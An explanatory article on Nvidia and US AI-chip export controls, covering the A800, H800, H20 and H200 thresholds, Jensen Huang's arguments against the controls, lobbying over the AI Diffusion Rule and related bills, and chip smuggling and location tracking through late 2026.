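# Jensen Huang and Nvidia's leadership on export controls and AI risk

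## The export rules and the chips Nvidia made for China

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI. It started in 1993 with graphics processors for video games, which proved well suited to AI because they perform huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Nvidia may sell in China through export controls, rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Nvidia has built slower chips to comply with them, while its leaders have argued that the rules are a mistake. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, has also become one of the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

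Huang was Nvidia's president and chief executive until November 12, 2026, when the company announced his resignation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). The board reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23 (NPR, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*). Kress tells investors each quarter what export controls have cost the company. Harvey Jones chairs the board, Ned Finkle heads government affairs, and Tim Teter is general counsel.

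The United States restricted exports of AI chips because a large model needs thousands of them and American firms design the best ones. In explaining its first general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers can be used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. Slightly before that rule, in late August 2022, the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to send its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China or Russia. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk.

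### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on October 7. It controlled only chips that met two thresholds. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The second was for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives that threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, totalled across all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to memory. BIS would review licence applications to send chips that met both thresholds to China with a presumption of denial, with a narrow exception for some American-headquartered users there.

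The data-rate test was a way to hold back the clusters that train large models while leaving smaller uses alone. No single chip can train a large model, so engineers split the work over thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step. If the links between them are slow, even fast processors sit idle.

Both thresholds nearly matched the A100's specifications. The chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 times 16), and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either figure, and it chose to slow the links. The A800, announced in November 2022, kept the A100's full arithmetic speed but had a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's arithmetic speed and links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The rule covered chips that "have or are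 programmable to have" the restricted data rate, so a cut that customers could reverse in software would not have counted. Nvidia said that customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit.

The best public evidence of how much the slower links mattered comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Its engineers described at length how they overlapped data transfers with arithmetic so that the slow links added little time. DeepSeek's result shows that a capable team could train a strong model on chips that the 2022 rule allowed, though one company's success doesn't show how much the slower links held back developers on average.

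### The 2023 limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reached a similar view a year before DeepSeek's report. On October 17, 2023, it announced a revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. The new rule dropped the data-rate test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that parameter.

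The rules now used two measures. Total processing performance is the old speed figure renamed, and equals trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. Performance density is that number divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the speed limit, to match one restricted chip, a workaround that the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Small chips that are powerful for their size score high on density even if their total performance is modest.

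The thresholds come in two tiers under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. Mondaq reproduces the upper tier and Export Compliance Daily the lower:

- 3A090.a: total processing performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b: total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

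The A800 and H800 fell into the upper tier because they kept their full arithmetic speed. CSET notes that the new criteria covered high-performing gaming chips and lower-performing data-centre chips as well as those needed for frontier models. Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090, exceeded the limit, and the company released a slightly slower version for China. The rules formally took effect on November 16, according to the National Law Review, but the government told Nvidia in October to stop shipping its data-centre chips immediately.

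For data centres, Nvidia responded with the H20, which reached Chinese customers in 2024. A comparison with the H100 shows how the limits are applied. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion, which assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the rule uses the lower figure. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance of 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Dividing that by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of about 19.4, also more than three times the upper-tier figure.

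The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance is 148 times 16, or 2,368, and on a die of the same 814 square millimetres its density is about 2.9. A chip below 2,400 is controlled only if its density reaches 3.2, so the H20 falls narrowly below both thresholds. At 150 trillion operations a second, it would have reached 2,400 and needed clearance. At its actual speed but on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, its density would have reached 3.2 and it would also have been controlled. Using such a large die for a modest amount of arithmetic is commercially odd and makes sense only as a way to stay under the rule's limits.

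| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Chip-to-chip data rate (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

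The last two columns show why Chinese companies wanted a chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. After BIS dropped the data-rate test, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full data rate of 900 gigabytes a second. The 2023 thresholds also did not limit memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it faster.

Memory speed matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can go through those parameters about 57 times a second, while the H100 can do so about 48 times. For a single user, then, the H20 is nearly a fifth faster. This advantage disappears with many users, because one pass through memory can serve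 many of them at once and arithmetic becomes the limit. At about 140 billion operations per token, the maximum is roughly 2,100 tokens a second for the H20 and 14,000 for the H100. The H20 is also poor for training, which requires a lot of arithmetic. But while the H20 was on the market, running models became a much larger share of AI computing, especially running reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer.

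### Compliance or evasion

Nvidia presents these chips as simple compliance. BIS published a numerical limit, the company sold products beneath it, and the rule did not forbid designing chips to fit the limit. There is also a policy argument for Nvidia's position, which is that thresholds are meant to show firms what they may sell, and they can't do that if a firm that stays under them is still doing wrong. Chinese buyers also got a worse product. The H20, for example, had 85% of the arithmetic capacity removed.

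Critics answer that export controls have a purpose beyond their numerical limits. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". On this view, Nvidia's engineers were looking for whatever each rule left unrestricted so that they could sell as much of it as possible. That was processing power under the 2022 rule, which set no ceiling on it for chips with slow enough links to other chips, and memory under the 2023 rule.

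The two readings answer different questions, one about legality and the other about effect. The A800, H800 and H20 were lawful when Nvidia sold them. The critics have a strong case that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the rules, since BIS itself concluded that chips under the 2022 limits remained useful for the training it wanted to prevent. The H20 is harder to judge. BIS had written about training in 2023, and the H20 is bad at training. Whether it defeated the purpose depends on whether the purpose included keeping China from running models at scale, which the government did not say clearly until 2025.

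### Licences, charges and payments

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. A few days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had left out both features. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement was separate from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports to most of the world and which the Trump administration dropped that May.

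Nvidia forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The charge came to $4.5 billion because the company found other uses for some of the materials. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* shows that gross margin for the year fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. The H20 charge accounts for about two of those 3.9 points.

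The government reversed its position in July. Huang met President Trump at the White House, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Fortune (2025) reported that the government issued the first licences that month and that a few Chinese customers had them by late August. In August the administration said that, as a condition of the licences, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of the proceeds from the licensed sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution bars taxes on exports and the 2018 export control statute bars fees for licence applications. Kress told investors at the end of August that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15% share into effect.

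By then the obstacle to H20 sales was the Chinese government. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including the possibility of tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door, but Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying them. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to China. It did sell about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shares Sink By 4% But Pare Back Losses As Firm* records. Kress said in August that H20 sales might reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if political tensions eased. They came to about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the November call, the large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese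 competitors. Fortune (2025) put the quarter's data-centre chip sales to China at essentially zero.

Trump went much further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, for which the same administration had demanded a licence eight months earlier. The permission did not extend to Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

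In January 2026 BIS wrote the decision into a rule that kept the licence requirement but changed how officials judge applications. They would decide case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, falls within both limits, while Blackwell's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds them. The rule added memory bandwidth to the formula, but set the limit high enough to let the H200 through. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the seller to certify that American customers would not go short. The total computing power of a given product shipped to China could not exceed half of that shipped to US customers. The 25% took the form of an import tariff, which Nvidia would pay when the chips, made in Taiwan, passed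 through the United States on their way to China. This avoided the constitutional objection to taxing exports.

### What Nvidia has sold since

US approval led to few sales. In February 2026, Kress said that the government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers but that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars* quotes her as adding that "we do not know whether any imports will be allowed into China". A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents not to let the chips in.

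On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, Kress said that H200 shipments to customers based in China, under US licences, had made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts data-centre revenue for the quarter at $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. Kress said the sales were also lowering the company's gross margin. In late 2023, she had told investors that China and the other destinations under the new controls had been bringing in 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue.

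Nvidia has grown very fast without that business. Data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Nvidia's release. Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, as reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Like Kress's August forecast, this forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

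## The case against export controls and the lobbying behind it

Huang argues that the controls hurt the United States more than they hurt China. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* quotes him calling them "a failure" at a press conference in Taipei in May 2025. His immediate target was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had just dropped, but his arguments applied equally to the limits on China. He repeated these arguments to investors a week later on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and defended them at length against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026.

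Huang's argument against export controls has five premises. China can make enough chips to build advanced AI, so refusing to sell to it does not stop it. About half of the world's AI researchers work there, and the company whose chips they write software for will lead in the rest of the world. If American firms stay out, Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips, will have the Chinese market to itself. Lost sales leave American firms with less to spend on research. Finally, China's military will not rely on American chips anyway. Huang concludes that Nvidia should be free to compete in China, although he accepts that American customers should get the newest chips first.

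### Whether China has enough chips

Patel tested the first premise by asking whether it would be dangerous for China to have the chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview and run millions of copies. Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because the model had found thousands of serious security flaws in common software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on "fairly mundane capacity" that China already has in abundance. Chinese factories are limited to an older 7-nanometre manufacturing process, but Huang said their chips roughly match Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H100, and that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

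Huawei has shown that combining a larger number of weaker chips can work. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips could do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's best 72-chip rack, using nearly four times the power and more than five times as many chips. Cheap electricity solves the power problem, but China still needs more chips, which it has trouble making.

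How many AI chips Huawei makes is disputed. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in a record year, without specifying which chips he was counting. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910Cs in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei may have exceeded these forecasts, but it would need about 25 times the output McGuire estimated to match Nvidia.

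Huawei's chips themselves are closer to Nvidia's. Patel suggested that the 910C has a third to a half of the H200's performance. By Huawei's own specifications, it has about four-fifths of the H200's arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. Making the chips work well in practice has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

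Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than its leading rivals because it was trained with less computation. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

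In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had likely trained its models on Nvidia chips, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports. He also accused Moonshot of building its Kimi model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another company's model, in this case Anthropic's. His statement did not establish that Moonshot had obtained the chips illegally. If he is right about the chips, one of China's best models depended on the American hardware that Huang describes as replaceable. It would also mean that the controls had not kept that hardware from Chinese companies, which helps Huang's case.

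The premise is partly true, since China has capable AI and a growing chip industry, and no export rule will eliminate either. But more Nvidia chips could still matter. Patel argued that every extra chip helps, both to train a better model and to run more copies of it. Huang called this reasoning extreme, but he did not show that the extra chips would be useless. He also said that China's computing power was "enormous" and, later in the same interview, that the United States had a hundred times more than anywhere else. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argued that the controls are holding Chinese AI back.

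### Developers, Huawei and lost sales

Huang's claim about developers depends on CUDA, the Nvidia platform that programmers use to write AI code for its chips. Code tuned for one company's chips usually runs worse on another's until someone reworks it. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to use. If those models run best on Nvidia chips, customers in the Middle East or Africa have a reason to buy them. Huang told Patel that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

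Patel answered that large companies already switch. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. He added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without preventing strong Chinese competitors from emerging. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, and cited the long survival of the x86 and Arm processor designs. Each has a point, because a frontier developer can pay engineers to move its software but a small firm that downloads a free model usually can't. Huang's premise is plausible for small firms, but it requires China to keep buying American chips, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the H20 and the H200.

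That also complicates the claim about Huawei. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. By October he said it had reached zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). US controls explain much of the fall, but by October the Chinese government was turning away chips that the US government had agreed to license. China was also subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022.

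Huang is right that Nvidia's absence from China helps Huawei, by bringing it revenue and customers who find the faults in its software. He said of his Chinese competitors, "They would love for us never to go back to China." But the benefit comes slowly. As long as factory capacity limits Huawei more than demand does, a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip mostly adds to the country's computing power, because someone else buys the Huawei chip it would have bought. Patel replied that the next few years matter most, because models capable of serious cyberattacks are arriving now.

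The weakest premise is that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research. Kress told investors in May 2025 that the Chinese market would grow to nearly $50 billion and that losing it would materially harm Nvidia's business. That was a serious prospect for a company with $44 billion in quarterly revenue. Since then, Nvidia's data-centre revenue has passed $107 billion a quarter with almost nothing from licensed sales to China. More revenue could pay for more research, but there is little sign that a lack of Chinese sales is limiting Nvidia's research.

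### The Chinese military, and what the conclusion needs

In July 2025 Huang told CNN that the United States did not need to worry about China's military using American chips, because the military could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off at any time. This is a sensible reason to doubt that the military would depend on American chips, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would benefit from them. Reuters had found in 2024, from public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. A larger problem for Huang's argument is that an army can use a model without owning the chips that trained it. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's H800s, and a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

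Huang faced the charge again when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said he had put national security at risk for profit and had lied to justify his sales to China. Huang told the senators that leaving China would mean permanently conceding 40% to 60% of the world.

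Huang's conclusion doesn't need all five premises. He could drop the one about research money and lose very little, but he needs some version of the claim that China already has enough chips, because the harm to security from selling depends on how much the sales would add. If Chinese chips are good enough to make the controls pointless, Chinese developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia, but if they would stay because Nvidia's chips are better, selling those chips makes Chinese AI stronger. Huang can argue that the extra strength is small and the hold on developers is lasting. That is possible, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the extra strength would be considerable. The case for selling older or slower chips is better than the case against controls in general, and Huang moves between the two.

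### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Earlier rules had concentrated on China and a few dozen other countries. This one required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
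- Most other countries, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, faced a national cap through 2027.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred.

The standard cap for each country was 790 million in total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 each. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count against it. Large cloud companies could apply for trusted status and build beyond the caps if they met security standards, kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. This restriction covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless their developers had published the weights.

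Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, criticized the rule in a statement on the company's website the day the administration announced it. He called it "unprecedented and misguided" and a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He said it would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs, do nothing for US security and weaken America's global competitiveness. He also praised the first Trump administration twice in the statement, which Nvidia published a week before Trump returned to office.

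Biden's officials saw the rule as a way to keep the most important data centres under friendly control. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it would ensure that companies trained the most advanced AI in the United States or allied countries, rather than moving that work abroad as they had with chips and batteries. The caps would also have made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips through third countries. Finkle's claim that the rule offered no security benefit looks weaker now. At the December 2026 hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained about Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all of which the rule would have capped. Finkle's complaint about the rule's breadth was stronger, since it treated even NATO members such as Poland as possible leaks.

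BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Nvidia got what it wanted, but Microsoft, Oracle and several governments had also objected, and no public evidence shows whose objections mattered most.

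### The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH Acts

With the rule gone, critics of Nvidia's China sales turned to Congress. The Republican senator Jim Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Because chips were scarce, this right of first refusal could have delayed sales to China indefinitely. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have gained priority, supported the act.

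Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the act addressed a problem that did not exist. Huang lobbied in person, meeting Trump and Republican senators on December 3, 2025. He told reporters that day that the act would do even more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. Congressional leaders left the act out of the final bill days later. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied for that result with White House backing. The January 2026 rule on the H200 kept part of the idea by protecting supply to American customers.

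The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some export decisions away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, soon after Trump approved H200 exports, and his committee backed it 42 to 2 the next month. It is modelled on the law that lets Congress review large arms sales. According to Faisal, the current version, which Banks has championed in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres.

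Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced it and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Nvidia changed its public position in November, after Huang's resignation.

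By December 4 the act was closer to becoming law than the GAIN AI Act had been. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have little choice but to sign, because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group campaigns for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%.

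The immediate cost to Nvidia would be small, because the administration already bars Blackwell sales to China and Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s there. The larger change is that Congress would also be involved in a decision Huang could once discuss with only the president.

Nvidia's spending on this lobbying is hard to determine. Companies must disclose their federal lobbying costs and the issues they raised each quarter, but they do not have to divide the total by bill. Nvidia disclosed about $640,000 for 2024. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation. That would be nearly eight times the 2024 total, but his figure cannot be confirmed from the disclosures.

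### Nvidia under Biden and Trump

Under Biden, Nvidia usually responded to a new rule by saying it would comply and then designing a chip that did. In May 2023, Huang told the Financial Times that the controls had left the company with its hands tied behind its back. But he criticized the policy more than the people responsible for it, and Nvidia did not openly attack the administration until Biden's last week in office.

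Huang has treated Trump very differently. On the May 2025 earnings call, he complained that Trump's new licence requirement for the H20 had closed the Chinese market, but he also said of the president, "He has a vision. And I trust him," according to CRN's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*. A week earlier, he had praised Trump for understanding that Biden's approach was wrong. Nvidia also gave Trump something to announce in April 2025, when it pledged to build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years with its manufacturing partners. It later gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a donation Huang defended at the Senate hearing as a gift to the country, according to the Associated Press report *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (Great Bend Post, 2026).

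Axios says Huang's relationship with the administration "has coincided with" major policy wins, and for most of them the evidence does not show that lobbying was the cause. In April 2025, NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The government sent Nvidia the licence requirement anyway, and on the day Nvidia announced its $500 billion pledge, officials confirmed that the requirement would last indefinitely. The administration reversed itself in July, days after Huang met Trump, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

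By Trump's own account, Huang affected the terms of at least one decision by bargaining down the government's share of H20 sales. Nvidia and the White House also sought the same result on the GAIN AI Act, and got it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang testified that Trump called him twice during his brief absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Few chief executives have such access, and in September Warren had been worried enough about it to ask Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in negotiations with China.

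## Smuggling, chip tracking and the investigations of 2026

An export control fails if a company with permission to buy a chip passes it on to one without. This is called diversion, and efforts to prevent it are part of compute governance, which means overseeing AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. Nvidia has had to take a position on three kinds of compute governance, which its public statements have sometimes blurred together:

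- Location verification is a technical check of where a particular chip is. It can reveal that a chip has moved, but the chip keeps working.
- Remote disabling lets a manufacturer or government switch a chip off from a distance, or stop it from starting without a valid licence.
- Rules on remote access limit who may use chips in another country's data centre over the internet. The chips stay where they are, so a location check would find nothing wrong.

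### Nvidia's position in 2025

In May 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group proposed a version in the House. The bill would have required location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law, and made exporters tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It would also have ordered a study of further safeguards, but it did not require remote disabling. Bill Foster, one of its House sponsors, also wanted chips that would not start without a licence. Nvidia had said that it could not track its products after selling them.

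The company gave its fullest answer that August, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers or hostile governments would eventually find. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access that researchers found to have serious flaws. He accepted that phones can be located and wiped remotely, but said their owners choose to turn those features on.

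This is a good argument against remote disabling but a much weaker one against location verification, which the Chip Security Act required and which gives nobody control over the chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be emphatic, because China's internet regulator had summoned it five days earlier over alleged back doors in the H20.

Nvidia said less about remote access. In 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully rent Nvidia chips located in most other countries, except for military uses, and Nvidia sold chips to the cloud companies that rented them out.

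### Huang's denials and the evidence

Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. That was true of its largest racks, but an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and is easy to ship by freight. Earlier that month, when Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales".

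There was already evidence of diversion when Huang spoke. In February 2025, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that officials suspected of containing Nvidia chips, in a case involving $390 million of sales. In June, weeks after he spoke, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, since it serviced and supported only authorized products. In December, US prosecutors announced that a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

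The estimates are uncertain because smugglers hide their sales, but the criminal cases were enough to refute Huang's claim of "no evidence". He could have made the narrower claim that Nvidia had no evidence against its own direct customers.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, seven months after Cotton introduced his bill, Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that could estimate where its chips were. Customers install a program that sends readings from their servers to a service Nvidia runs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three uses: viewing a company's chips around the world, monitoring their health, and verifying their integrity through cryptography. The cryptographic check helps show that a reading comes from a genuine chip rather than software imitating one.

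Nvidia said in 2025 that the location estimate could use the time a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip covers at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion can delay messages even from a nearby chip.

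Customers see the results on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's November 2026 announcement, they can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Its main weakness is that it only reports on chips whose owners run it. If a smuggler removes the software or disconnects the server, the readings stop without showing where the chip has gone. Even when a chip is where it should be, the tool can't establish whether the person renting it works for a Chinese company. Mollman and Feldman report that when Senator Andy Kim asked about such renters at the December 2026 hearing, Huang said that they were not his customers and that knowing the end users was "a real problem". He also said that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

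Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of what Nvidia has sold. Huang said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells, counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately. That comes to about 7 million packages, and 100,000 would be 1.4% of them. Quarterly data-centre revenue has more than doubled since then, so the share is now probably below 1%.

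### The remote access rule

A new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Martin reports that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

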